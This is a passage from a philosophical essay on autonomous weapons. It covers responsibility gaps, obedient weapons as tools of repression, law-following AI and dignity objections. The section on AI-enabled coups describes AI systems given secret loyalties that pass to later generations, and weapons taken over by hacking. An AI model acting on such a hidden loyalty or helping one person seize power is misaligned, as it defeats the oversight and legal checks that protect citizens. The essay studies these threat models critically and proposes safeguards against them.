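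That seems right for a single strike within the hour. It is less convincing for a weapon that hunts for several days, because the value of its targets will change and the commander can't know who will be standing near them. A perfect weapon would take the new facts into account, but it would still weigh civilian lives against military advantage at a rate that somebody chose beforehand, as Arkin's governor does with its table. So perfection would answer the complaint that machines would weigh badly, but not the complaint that people ought to do the weighing, and it would leave open what the rate should be.

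### Sparrow's argument

Whoever chooses that rate ought to answer for the deaths that follow. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that if a weapon is autonomous enough, nobody can answer for the deaths it causes. His argument became the best-known moral case against these weapons, and Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) drew on it. In his example, a drone knowingly bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because guarding them would be too great a burden or to avenge other robots. A human who did this would be tried for war crimes, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when a drone does it.

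1. In a just war, it must be possible to hold somebody responsible for each death.
2. It would not be fair to hold the weapon's programmers responsible.
3. It would not be fair to hold the commander responsible.
4. It makes no sense to hold the machine responsible.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow defends the requirement of responsibility mainly as a matter of respect. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing our enemies, he writes, we treat them "like vermin". The families of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible and what the reasons were. The requirement also has a practical purpose, because a law against war crimes is not much use without people to prosecute. He accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody is to blame. He objects to a weapon only if it is *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes, and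 he thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

Sparrow argues that the programmers are not responsible for the weapon's mistakes, because they may have warned the buyer that it could attack the wrong targets. More importantly, if the weapon learns from experience, it may do things that they could neither predict nor control. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

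If "autonomous" just means "unpredictable", Sparrow thinks a commander who accepted the risk of using the weapon can be held responsible for its mistakes, as an artillery officer is for a shell that accidentally lands in the wrong place. But armies want these weapons because they choose targets well. The more the weapon chooses, the less the commander's orders determine who dies, and at some point it becomes unfair to punish the commander for the choice.

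Holding the machine itself responsible would involve punishing it. Docking its wages or damaging its circuits would not be punishment unless it suffered in a way that could move us to pity. A machine that suffered in that way would be a person in the moral sense, so sending it to war would be no improvement on sending a human soldier.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make real decisions but do not fully understand what they are doing. The adults who send these children to fight do not fully control their decisions, yet the children cannot justly be punished as adults. He expects that, for the foreseeable future, autonomous weapons will likewise act without full human control but be unable to bear responsibility for what they do.

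Sparrow thinks the problem of responsibility grows as machines become more capable of choosing, whereas most other contingent objections weaken as the technology improves. He concedes that the weapons of 2007 raised no new problem of responsibility, because they were still like artillery. The problem would go away only if the machines became persons.

### Who could answer for an imperfect weapon

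Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the example of child soldiers against him. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that began in Uganda, abducted children and made them fight. The group's leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him arm the children are clearly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Simpson and Müller contrast this with the murder of James Bulger, a British toddler whom two ten-year-olds abducted and killed in 1993. If the boys' parents could not have foreseen it, perhaps nobody was fully responsible. But Kony gave children weapons and led them out to kill, and an officer who deploys a robot is more like Kony than like the parents. The robot being nearly fit to be trusted does not excuse the officer, just as someone who lets a learner drive alone is negligent however close the learner is to passing the test.

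This reply works well against a commander who should have known better, but less well if the weapon has a long and spotless record. An officer who launches such a weapon is neither wicked nor careless, and if it then bombs prisoners for reasons of its own, he seems mainly to have been unlucky.

Simpson and Müller accept that some deaths caused by military robots would be nobody's fault, and they compare them to deaths in a bridge collapse. An engineer builds a bridge to survive any flood worth planning for, and a flood expected only once in 300 years destroys it. Nobody is to blame for the deaths if the money for a stronger bridge was better spent elsewhere. Armies could likewise use robots that occasionally malfunction and kill civilians, on two conditions. The robots must put enemy civilians at less risk of unjust death than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as the technology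 allows. If human troops would expose each civilian in a district to a one in 1,000 chance of such a death and robots to one in 2,000, the robots meet the first condition, but they fail the second if engineers could have achieved one in 5,000.

Sparrow also allows for accidents, so the disagreement is largely about how often deaths would be no one's fault, and it narrows as the weapons improve. A weapon that never malfunctioned would end the disagreement over blameless malfunctions. Simpson and Müller add that if anyone can build robots that reliable, building them is obligatory.

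Other philosophers have questioned what kind of control responsibility requires. Suppose an officer sends a drone to patrol a valley and attack any enemy vehicle it finds. She controls whether any lorry in the valley is at risk, because without her order the drone would have stayed on the ground, but she does not control which lorry it hits. Someone who fires blindly into a crowd doesn't choose the victim either, and nobody thinks this is a defence. I find this argument more persuasive than the comparison with child soldiers, since it does not depend on the officer having been negligent. It shows that she is responsible for imposing the risk. It is less clear whether she is also responsible for the particular death, which is what the family will ask about.

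Looking for a single culprit may be a mistake. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, points out that a military hierarchy already distributes responsibility among people at different levels and limits what each may decide. If a weapon works within that hierarchy, its creators and its civilian and military superiors can share responsibility for it. Arkin agrees that humans must always bear the responsibility, because robots are not moral agents, and would hold scientists, industrialists and policymakers to account alongside commanders and soldiers. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever the machines do.

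A government could pass a law to this effect. Critics answer that legal liability is not moral responsibility. As Simpson and Müller themselves say, strict liability can hold someone liable for a failure without implying any blame. A general might volunteer to go to prison if a robot committed a massacre, and we might admire him for it, but volunteering would not make him guilty of the massacre. Sparrow would add that punishing him might itself be unjust. Horowitz sees this problem with holding commanders accountable for malfunctions that were not their fault, though he notes that the threat would at least discourage them from using weapons they did not trust.

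The law is also less ready to fill the gap than these proposals suggest. Commanders are already criminally liable for foreseeable crimes by their subordinates, even without sharing the subordinates' guilty state of mind, but Jenks and Roff (2022), in *AI Enabled Weapons*, think this doctrine will have to change for autonomous systems. A carmaker can promise to pay for any accident its driverless cars cause, but a civilian whom a weapon wrongly targets has no real legal recourse, as the philosopher Peter Asaro says in the Future of Life Institute's *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?* This is partly a complaint about war in general. When an American Patriot missile battery malfunctioned in 2003 and shot down allied aircraft, nobody was held personally accountable, and Horowitz asks whether autonomous weapons should have to meet a higher standard than the weapons we have now.

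### Responsibility for the three perfect weapons

These replies all deal with weapons that can go wrong. If the weapon is perfect, the answer depends on what it is aligned with.

An intent-aligned weapon bombs surrendering soldiers only if its commander wants them dead. Sparrow excuses commanders because their orders do not determine what the weapon does, but here the commander's wishes determine it completely, so he is as responsible as if he had used a rifle. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, thinks the most pressing danger is that commanders will use these systems as a pretext for giving up responsibility for their own judgment. Perfect intent alignment would remove that pretext, because nobody could claim that the machine had done something its commander did not intend.

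In one awkward case, the commander orders an attack on enemy vehicles without considering fuel lorries driven by conscripted villagers. The weapon finds one, correctly predicts that he would want it destroyed, and destroys it. He did not decide to kill that driver, and we don't usually hold people responsible for what they would have decided. But he knowingly chose a weapon that fills gaps in his orders by predicting what he would want. If he sees the burnt lorry and approves, it is hard to see what defence he would have.

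The law-aligned weapon never knowingly breaks the law of war, so there is no crime to prosecute in Sparrow's trial. The commander still answers for his orders, including lawful ones that a better person would not have given, such as the order to kill the boy on the hillside. Whoever set the weapon's limit on civilian deaths shares the responsibility for them. That person may be an official nobody on the battlefield has heard of, and could take some work to find. But this problem is familiar in large organisations, and Schulzke's chain of command seems a reasonable place to start.

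The morally aligned weapon is the difficult case. Suppose a commander tells it to protect a village, and it kills a young man walking towards the well. It has correctly inferred from many small signs that he is carrying a bomb and that nothing else will stop him in time. The commander did not intend this death, could not have predicted it, and might have let the man pass.

Strictly speaking, there is no responsibility gap, because that requires a wrongful death. The weapon judged correctly, so nobody needs to be punished. But Sparrow's requirement covers every death in war, including justified ones, and he thinks the family should be able to learn who was responsible and why. A perfect weapon could give the reasons in more detail than most soldiers could, but no person would have weighed those reasons and decided to kill. The commander can tell the man's mother that he sent a weapon whose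 judgment is always right, which is a good explanation of why he trusted it. He is the only person who has to answer to her, whereas if he had sent a soldier, the soldier would also have had to answer for pulling the trigger.

How much this matters depends on whether responsibility for sending the weapon is enough. Simpson and Müller would presumably say that it is, and they are right if the purpose of responsibility is to deter and punish crimes, since the perfect weapon commits none. But if the purpose is to make someone face the decision to kill a particular man, improving the machine's judgment does not help, and may make things worse, because people have less reason to check a machine that is always right. This part of the objection does not depend on the machine's flaws and has little to do with blame.

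Someone who cares about responsibility above all has a reason to prefer the intent-aligned weapon, because every shot it fires, including any at prisoners, carries out a commander's will.

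## The danger of a weapon that never refuses an order

An intent-aligned weapon does whatever its commander wants, which makes it easy to say who is responsible for a death. That obedience would also appeal to a ruler planning a massacre. Better engineering weakens most objections to autonomous weapons but strengthens this one, because a more reliable robot army would be more useful to a tyrant.

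### When soldiers refuse

On 26 February 1917, by the calendar Russia then used, soldiers of the Volynsky Regiment fired on demonstrators in the centre of Petrograd and killed dozens. The next morning they refused to go out again, killed their commanding officer and went to win over the neighbouring barracks. By that night tens of thousands of soldiers had joined the revolt, and within a week the tsar had abdicated.

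In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted the Alpha Group, an elite KGB unit, to storm the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin was holding out. The unit's officers thought they could take the building, but only by killing many people. They refused, and the coup collapsed within a day.

Refusal can also fail. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, the general commanding China's 38th Army, refused to lead it into Beijing against the student protesters. The government sent him to prison and found other officers, and in June the army killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. Other refusals spare one person but are too small to check anybody's power. George Orwell, fighting against Franco's forces in Spain, didn't shoot an enemy soldier because the man was holding up his trousers with both hands as he ran.

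In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch argued that autonomous weapons would remove this kind of restraint. It grants that freedom from fear and rage has some merit, but says that a soldier who feels nothing is also more willing to kill. Armies know this and train recruits towards "something close to a 'robot psychology'", a phrase the report quotes. The training never works completely, because soldiers can still see their own children or neighbours in the people in front of them. A robot would not need the training, so autonomous weapons would be "perfect tools of repression" for an autocrat, who now has to worry that even hardened troops will turn on him if he orders them to fire on their own people. Human Rights Watch adds that leaders may be more willing to start wars if they are not risking their own soldiers' lives.

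The argument relies too heavily on compassion. Part of its support is the political scientist Armin Krishnan's claim that most people would rather die than kill somebody, which is hard to reconcile with the history of war. The soldiers in Petrograd and Moscow probably had mixed motives, including fear of ending up on the losing side. But whatever soldiers' motives are, a ruler has to wonder whether they will obey, and a perfectly obedient weapon would remove that doubt.

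In its March 2026 response to the Pentagon, Human Rights Watch again mentioned protests, this time as complicated places where autonomous weapons would struggle. In 2012 it had also feared a weapon that could operate effectively at a protest and would obey an order to fire on the crowd.

### An army loyal to one person

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI share this fear. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as strategy, hacking and weapons design, along with robots that can fully replace soldiers. Even dictators today depend on soldiers, officials and workers, whose reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been "a crucial check on power". Once machines replace these people, one person might be able to seize power in a country, even an established democracy.

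This could happen without anyone plotting it. In one scenario, tension with a rival power is rising and the army is rushing to buy robots. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that they obey his orders. The makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody decides which comes first. If he later gives an illegal order, the robots may carry it out.

The head of an AI company might instead build a secret loyalty into its AI systems, which each generation would pass on to the next one it helps design, until it reaches the army's systems. Or a small group with far better hacking tools than anyone else might take over weapons that had no secret loyalty. None of these people would need the whole army, because a small force can succeed if the rest of the army stands aside. Davidson and colleagues note that sixty soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now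 Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981.

None of this requires the machines to be misaligned. A secretly loyal weapon may be perfectly intent-aligned, but with someone the generals have never suspected. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about the research, concluded that alignment would seem to be working if someone told AI systems to take over a country and they then handed that person the power.

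The coups in Dahomey and Ghana also show a drawback of having soldiers who can disobey, since in both of them soldiers turned on their own government. An army of machines that obeyed only the president would never do that, but it would leave everyone else less protected from the president. Some people might accept that trade in a country where the army seizes power every few years, but it looks like a bad one in established democracies, where soldiers rarely attempt coups anyway.

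Human Rights Watch wants to ban autonomous weapons. Davidson and colleagues expect military competition to drive automation, and they propose rules for it. Different weapons could report to different officers, or a large group of weapons could need several people's approval before acting. They also want armies to buy from more than one supplier and keep a hard-coded off switch. More tentatively, they suggest that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. Any domestic uprising would then be left to human soldiers, who could refuse orders as soldiers did in Petrograd and Moscow. Although the two groups disagree about the remedy, both worry about who would control a weapon that works.

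### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Engineers could build machines that sometimes refuse orders, as Arkin tried to do with his ethical governor. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader proposal for AI agents that do the work of government officials, including operating military drones. It argues that these agents should serve the people they work for but refuse to break important laws, above all criminal and constitutional law, and that governments should have to test them for this before using them in dangerous roles.

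The alternative they fear is an "AI henchman" that obeys the law only to keep its boss out of trouble, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped. On a podcast from Lawfare, an American legal publication, O'Keefe called henchmen "perfectly loyal". A perfectly intent-aligned weapon is a henchman whenever its commander wants one.

In an imagined case set in 2032, a president who is losing an election race secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate her opponent. Human soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, and this would surely be one. They would also have a selfish reason to disobey, because they could go to prison even if the courts held that the president could not. The AI agents would have no such fear. So a human army restrains a ruler partly through its soldiers' self-interest, which an argument about compassion leaves out.

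A weapon that followed only the law of war would not protect a crowd of protesters, because that law applies to armed conflicts, and a demonstration is not one, even if it turns into a riot. The weapon would also have to follow criminal law, the constitution or human rights treaties, so somebody would have to decide which laws to program into it.

O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to morality as the standard because, in a republic, the law has more legitimacy than values chosen by a technology company. This is a good argument for a republic, but Human Rights Watch was worried about autocrats, who can change the law before giving the order. East Germany's border law, as the state applied it, allowed guards to shoot people who were trying to leave. In February 1989, guards at the Berlin Wall killed Chris Gueffroy, who was twenty. After reunification, a court convicted the man who fired the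 fatal shot, reasoning that some killings are so plainly wrong that no such law can excuse them. A guard could have deliberately missed, but a machine that carried out every order East German law permitted would have shot him.

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the law permits many immoral acts and sometimes requires them, and they do not want law to be the only constraint. International law could be a second barrier. East Germany, for example, had joined a treaty protecting both the right to life and the right to leave one's country. But a state that builds its own weapons decides which laws to put in them, and the states with the worst laws have the least reason to include international law.

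Even good laws need interpreting. In the United States, Justice Department lawyers can issue interpretations on the president's behalf that bind the rest of the executive branch, and in 2002 they advised that the CIA could lawfully waterboard a prisoner. A machine that followed their reading would have had no ground for refusing an order to do so. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having the machine predict what a court would decide, but many of the rules that bind a president never come before a court. Under this approach, one judge's ruling might also change the behaviour of every such machine, so they suggest sending these disputes to a randomly chosen panel from around the country.

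Davidson and colleagues run into the same difficulty. If the machines follow the intentions of whoever wrote their rules, that person has too much power. If they defer to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. If they interpret the rules themselves, an ambitious leader could use AI advisers to search for a loophole that human officers would never take seriously.

The loophole would not work on a weapon perfectly aligned to the law, at least where the law has a right answer. But perfect alignment does not settle who is the lawful president when two people claim the office and the constitution is unclear. Nor does it stop a ruler from replacing the standard that a corrigible weapon follows, perhaps overnight. Rulers replace unreliable soldiers too, but a purge takes time and people notice it.

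Even a lawful government has reasons to dislike a perfect law-aligned weapon, which refuses only unlawful orders. The government gives up the final decision on what is lawful, as well as the emergency exception that Walzer defended. Its enemies may have weapons that obey every order. They could also try to provoke refusals, for instance by painting red crosses on ammunition lorries, since even a perfect weapon can act only on what it can find out.

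According to Human Rights Watch, the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's restrictions and then swiftly signed a deal with OpenAI, which agreed to "any lawful use". That wording alone does not make a system law-following, which depends on whether the machine checks that a use is lawful or leaves the question to the customer.

### Soldiers who obeyed

This argument may overestimate how willing human soldiers are to refuse orders. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion ordered about 500 men to kill the Jews of Józefów, in Poland, but said that any of the older men who did not feel up to it could step out. About a dozen stepped out at first. The battalion shot some 1,500 people that day, mostly women, children and the old. In March 1968 American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, many of them on an officer's orders. A few soldiers refused to fire, and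 a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and some of the villagers to save them, but the soldiers had already killed many others.

Soldiers also commit crimes that nobody ordered. In 2006, American soldiers at Mahmudiyah in Iraq raped a fourteen-year-old girl and murdered her and her family. An intent-aligned weapon would never attack a family unless its commander wanted it to. A weapon aligned with the law of war would also have refused the orders to kill civilians at Józefów and My Lai.

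Whether obedient machines are an improvement on soldiers depends on who commands them. They prevent the crimes that soldiers commit on their own initiative, but if the commander is murderous, they also remove any chance that his orders will be refused. That loss can outweigh the gain, because a state can kill millions, far more than a handful of soldiers can kill by themselves.

Refusal doesn't have to be common to be useful, either. Suppose a ruler needs twenty units to clear the streets of the capital, and each has a one in ten chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. Real soldiers influence one another, so this is only an illustration, but Petrograd shows how quickly one unit's refusal can spread. A ruler who cannot be sure of the troops may never give the order, and such cases can't be counted from histories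 of massacres. Twenty machine units with the same software and the same information will all obey or all refuse, and the ruler can test beforehand which they will do.

### A complaint about power

This objection concerns concentrated power more than machine killing. If drugs or conditioning had made human soldiers incapable of disobeying, they would be just as dangerous in a tyrant's hands. Machines without weapons can raise the same problem. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine an AI warden that tricks prison staff into withholding a prisoner's medicine. The prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged, and gaps in American law leave nobody to sue. But a single Harpy drone circling over an enemy radar adds almost nothing to a ruler's power over his own people.

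The objection falls between a contingent one and one of principle, because it gets stronger as the technology improves but better institutions could answer it. Amodei's worry about a drone army is an example. A country could divide command of its weapons among many officers, forbid their use at home and keep enough human soldiers to resist them. The objection would then be much weaker, even though machines would still be choosing whom to kill.

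Perfect alignment therefore does not answer this part of the humanitarian case, and perfect intent alignment makes it harder to answer. The danger of repression justifies strict limits on who may command autonomous weapons and how many, and perhaps a ban if nobody trusts those limits to last. But it does not explain why it would be wrong for a machine to kill the tank crew. A soldier given the same order would almost certainly have fired too, so the crew lose very little protection when a machine replaces him.

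## Whether being killed by a machine violates human dignity

Many opponents of autonomous weapons would say that killing the tank crew with a machine violates the crew's dignity. They accept that the crew are lawful targets and that a soldier could have killed them with the same shell. But they object that an army that leaves the decision to kill to a machine treats the people in the tank as things to clear out of the way.

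Peter Asaro argued along these lines in 2012. Heyns did so in his 2013 report to the UN and more fully in 2017, and Human Rights Watch has made the argument in several reports. The political scientists Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), urged campaigners to put it first. The versions differ, but most of them fit this outline:

1. It is wrong to treat any person as a mere object.
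2. A machine can process a person only as data, because it cannot understand what a person is or what it means to kill one.
3. To kill someone on the decision of such a machine is to treat him as a mere object.
4. It is therefore wrong to let a machine decide to kill anyone, whether soldier or civilian.

The first premise goes back to Immanuel Kant, who held that people have a worth beyond any price. Rosert and Sauer also find it in the opening article of Germany's constitution. Human Rights Watch supports the second premise by saying that an inanimate machine cannot comprehend what is lost when someone dies, and Heyns supports it by saying that a computer literally turns its targets into ones and zeros. Most of the disagreement is about the third premise.

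The dignity argument does not depend on how well the machine aims, so Rosert and Sauer think it is less open to a technical fix than the usual legal argument, which rests on the rule of distinction. Earlier campaigns against anti-personnel mines and cluster bombs succeeded by showing that these weapons cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, and the campaign against autonomous weapons adopted the same argument. Rosert and Sauer believe this argument is true for now but may have an "expiration date". It also suggests that the weapons are acceptable if they kill only soldiers, or if armies use them only where there are no civilians, such as on the high seas. Rosert and Sauer complain that diplomats neglect dignity. Of the ten guiding principles that governments considered in Geneva in 2018, five were about law and none mentioned dignity.

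Stop Killer Robots calls it "digital dehumanisation" when a system turns people into data and then acts on the data in ways that harm them. The term therefore also covers software that helps the police or border guards pick people out. This breadth helps the coalition find allies, but it doesn't explain why killing by machine is worse than killing by soldier. Turning people into data doesn't always demean them. A surgical robot would no more understand what a person is than a weapon does, but most of us, as the philosopher Bernhard Koch points out in *Human Dignity and “Autonomous” Robotics*, would let a robot take out our appendix if robots did it better than surgeons.

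The British campaign group Article 36, in *War criminality* (2022), calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, as opposed to military vehicles, and on any that people cannot meaningfully control. A weapon that detects tanks by their shape and heat signature would kill the crew without turning them into data, and Article 36 could accept it if people kept enough control. Heyns leans the other way, since he thinks that people who die incidentally are even more clearly treated as objects than the people a machine targets. If he is right, being turned into data cannot be what makes killing by machine wrong.

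### What dignity means here

In a 2018 post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the philosopher and Swiss diplomat Ariadna Pop considered two accounts of dignity. One defines dignity as the worth people have because they can make their own choices. Killing people against their will takes away that ability, but an air strike does so as completely as an autonomous weapon does.

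On the other account, dignity is a high rank that once belonged to nobles and now belongs to everybody. Perhaps it is an insult to people of that rank to be killed by something lower. Pop thinks this account would suit the critics better than the one they usually give. But a virus is also lower than a person, and nobody thinks influenza violates the dignity of the people it kills. This objection is weakened by the fact that nobody sends influenza. If a jailer set dogs on a prisoner, many people would think he had degraded the prisoner in a way that shooting him would not. But Pop also asks why an intelligent machine must rank below us, and the example of the dogs doesn't answer that.

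The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, an early critic of the argument, ties dignity to a short list of basic rights, such as the right not to be severely humiliated. Amanda Sharkey (2019) reports in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* that Birnbacher accepts that autonomous weapons could violate the dignity of civilians by keeping them in constant dread, though remotely piloted drones can do the same. He thinks soldiers have no such complaint, because they know what war involves. Zając (2020), who shares most of Birnbacher's doubts, notes in *No Right To Mercy* that this goes too far. The law forbids killing soldiers by treachery or in ways that cause needless suffering, so an attacker can wrong a soldier he is allowed to kill. The question is whether using a machine to kill the soldier also wrongs him.

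Sharkey, a computer scientist who wants a ban, concludes that autonomous weapons violate dignity on several accounts of what dignity is, but that other weapons do too. She advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone. Rosert and Sauer answer the charge that dignity is vague by pointing out that the law of war already depends on vague ideas, such as proportionality and unnecessary suffering. That is a fair reply, but lawyers can at least describe what an attacker does to cause unnecessary suffering, such as firing glass fragments that a surgeon cannot find on an X-ray. Someone who appeals to dignity likewise needs to describe what the machine does to its victim.

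Heyns draws on a 2006 case in which Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner, partly because doing so would violate the dignity of the passengers. The case shows that a court may put dignity ahead of saving lives, but it does not show that machines are the problem, since the minister and the pilot would both have been human. Heyns compares the legislators to programmers, since both decide in advance that a category of people may die. But the court also held that the air force could shoot down a plane with only the attackers on board, because this would hold them responsible for what they had chosen to do. Enemy soldiers have more in common with the attackers than with the passengers, although conscripts did not choose to fight.

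### Two fighters

In a hypothetical case, two fighters from the same militia are each carrying mortar shells along a mountain track at night, miles from any civilian. A drone circles above each man, and both drones have the same kind of thermal image, record of the man's movements and missile. A pilot watching a screen on another continent selects the first man and fires. The second drone has no pilot, and its software selects the second man and fires. Both men die instantly, without having heard anything.

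The second man felt no more pain or fear than the first, the information about him was just as good, and the attack was just as lawful. If his death wronged him in a way the first man's did not, the difference must lie in how the decision to kill him came about.

Two older weapons make it harder to find the difference between being killed by a machine and being killed by a person. An officer enters the coordinates of a barracks into a cruise missile, which hits the building an hour later. He has never seen the soldiers asleep inside and does not know how many there are. A landmine explodes when somebody steps on it. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, puts such mines at one end of a spectrum of autonomy, since in a sense they "decide" when to explode based on a pressure sensor.

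| | Pilot with a screen | Autonomous weapon | Cruise missile | Landmine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did a person choose this victim? | Yes | No | Only the building | No |
| Did anybody see him before he died? | Yes, on the screen | No | No | No |
| Could a person have relented at the last moment? | Yes | No | Not after launch, unless the missile can be recalled | No |
| Did a machine sort people into those to kill and those to spare? | No | Yes | No | No |

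If being killed by a machine violates dignity because nobody chose the particular victim, landmines violate it too, and cruise missiles do to some extent. If the reason is that nobody saw the victim, both weapons violate it fully. The autonomous weapon differs from them only in that it sorts people into targets and non-targets. But sorting also protects civilians, and a mine that kills without sorting is surely no more respectful.

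The dignity argument may still be sound if it condemns mines too. Most governments have banned anti-personnel mines, and someone who cares about dignity can treat the argument as one more reason for the ban. But Koch warns that anyone who objects to reducing people to data must also condemn other weapons that do so, and governments that have used those weapons successfully are unlikely to agree.

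### Who makes the decision

Many defenders of the argument say the wrong lies in the process, not the death. Asaro thinks people have no authority to use lethal force without applying their minds to it, and cannot delegate to a machine an authority they lack. Heyns agrees, and wants somebody to "sign off" on the conclusion that force is necessary. He compares autonomous weapons to mandatory death penalty laws, which stop judges from considering the person in front of them.

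Zając replies that a process that reliably gets the right answer must respond to the right features of each case, so it cannot be arbitrary. A perfect weapon would take account of the individual, which a mandatory sentence prevents a court from doing. But this reply does not answer someone who thinks that human deliberation matters for its own sake. Deliberation probably does matter for its own sake in court, partly because a court owes the defendant its reasons. War is different because, as Saxon (2016) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, soldiers have never had to give an enemy soldier a reason for killing him.

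It is also unclear how much deliberation is enough. The pilot thought about one man and the officer about a barracks. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon also deliberates about what it should attack, where and for how long. An order to shell everyone in a trench now is narrower than an order to attack any fighter found in a valley this week, but a commander can give either without considering the victims one by one. A requirement to deliberate therefore limits how broad an order may be. It would rule out a very broad order to human gunners and might allow a very narrow one to a machine.

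Deane Baker and Kevin Jon Heller both regard autonomous weapons as instruments that carry out human decisions, according to Renic and Schwarz's *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023). On this view, no machine decides to kill anyone. Renic and Schwarz call such observations "true but incomplete", because engineers train these weapons as well as programming them, and much of the calculation happens without supervision. The dispute continued in 2025, when Schwarz and Renic published *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, a commentary on Heller.

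Perfect alignment makes a difference here that Rosert and Sauer do not allow for. The commander of an intent-aligned weapon may not know that the second fighter exists, but the weapon kills that man because of what the commander wants. The more faithfully a weapon follows its commander, the harder it is to say that the decision was the machine's. A morally aligned weapon might kill somebody its commander would have spared, and then it is much more natural to say that the machine decided.

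### A killer without a mind

Koch's account does not depend on who made the decision. He thinks that whoever kills a human being should at least be aware of killing one. The pilot meets this condition, but a machine without consciousness cannot. Koch says that for such a machine, killing a person is no different from moving a pile of stones or potatoes. He admits that his argument rests on an intuition, and he thinks campaigners for a ban should give weight to other arguments, especially those about security.

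Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, believes that this intuition lies behind most talk of dignity in the debate. He imagines a weapon that goes to great lengths to preserve life, kills only when it has to, and takes more account of human life than an exhausted soldier might. He suspects that Heyns would still reject it. If so, the objection cannot be that the machine is careless or stupid. Haiden compares the weapon to a newspaper critic with no feeling for music who reviews a piano recital. The pianist has some reason to feel slighted, even if the critic is conscientious. But the pianist might also be pleased to get a widely read critic who could help his career, so whether the review is a slight depends on what people think the newspaper's choice of critic expresses. Haiden concludes that killing by a non-conscious machine does not necessarily violate dignity.

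Perfect alignment doesn't answer Koch's objection, because alignment concerns what a weapon does, not whether it has experiences. But the commander knows that he is sending the machine to kill people, and Koch has to explain why the commander's awareness isn't enough. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a barracks has never seen the men inside. If he is still sufficiently aware of killing them, the commander seems sufficiently aware too. If he isn't, Koch's condition rules out much of modern artillery.

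Another question is how much awareness the killer needs. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch wrote in 2018 that anyone who takes a life must truly understand its value and the significance of its loss. Zając doubts that more than a tiny fraction of soldiers have ever killed with that understanding, even among those who fought well in a just cause. A pilot near the end of a long shift may fire without giving the man on the screen a thought. If it is enough that the pilot *could* have thought about him, then the difference between the first fighter's death and the second's is that the first was killed by someone with an ability he did not use.

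That ability might still matter, because the pilot could have used it to show mercy. Heyns tells the story of Franz Stigler, a German pilot who came across a damaged Allied bomber in December 1943. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a medal, but he escorted it to safety. Heyns concedes that most people under attack in modern war have no real chance of appealing to the enemy's humanity. He still thinks the hope of doing so matters, and that autonomous weapons would take it away.

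Zając considers mercy the only dignity argument that stands on its own, but he thinks it too weak to justify a ban. As the Confederates abandoned Richmond in 1865, the Union general Ulysses Grant chose not to shell troops fleeing across a bridge, and his men had to fight those troops again over the following week. Perfect alignment also answers part of the argument, since a morally aligned weapon would hold its fire whenever a decent person ought to, as it does with the boy on the hillside. Its targets could not hope that another human being would relent, but neither can the soldiers asleep in the barracks.

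### A contract between soldiers

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, look for an objection to autonomous weapons that does not apply equally to long-range weapons guided by humans. They treat fighting between soldiers as a kind of contract. Each soldier gives up the right not to be attacked and in return gains permission to attack enemy soldiers. But he gives up that right only to agents who understand the value of human life and can decide not to take it. A machine cannot hold this permission, and a commander cannot transfer his own to it. On this view, a soldier killed by a pilot has no complaint, because the pilot was a party to the contract, but one killed by a machine does, however good the machine's aim was.

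This gives the second fighter a grievance that perfect alignment does not remove, and it explains why the cruise missile is different, since a human being used his own permission to kill when he fired it. But the argument depends on such a contract existing. Skerker and colleagues model the contract on volunteers and leave conscripts for later, and many philosophers deny that soldiers fighting for an unjust cause gain any permission to kill. Skerker and colleagues say they want to put an existing aversion into words and do not expect to convince sceptics.

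It is also doubtful that the contract excludes killing by machines. Soldiers have marched into minefields for well over a century, and a recruit who enlists today can expect that machines may target him. If military practice settles what soldiers agree to, widespread use of autonomous weapons would change the agreement. And if Baker and Heller are right that the weapon is only an instrument, the commander is using his own permission to kill, not transferring it to the weapon.

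### Systematic killing

A common reply to all these arguments is that human targeting became impersonal long ago. Aircrews bombed cities they could barely see, and gunners fire at map references. Renic and Schwarz agree about the history but think it counts against machine killing.

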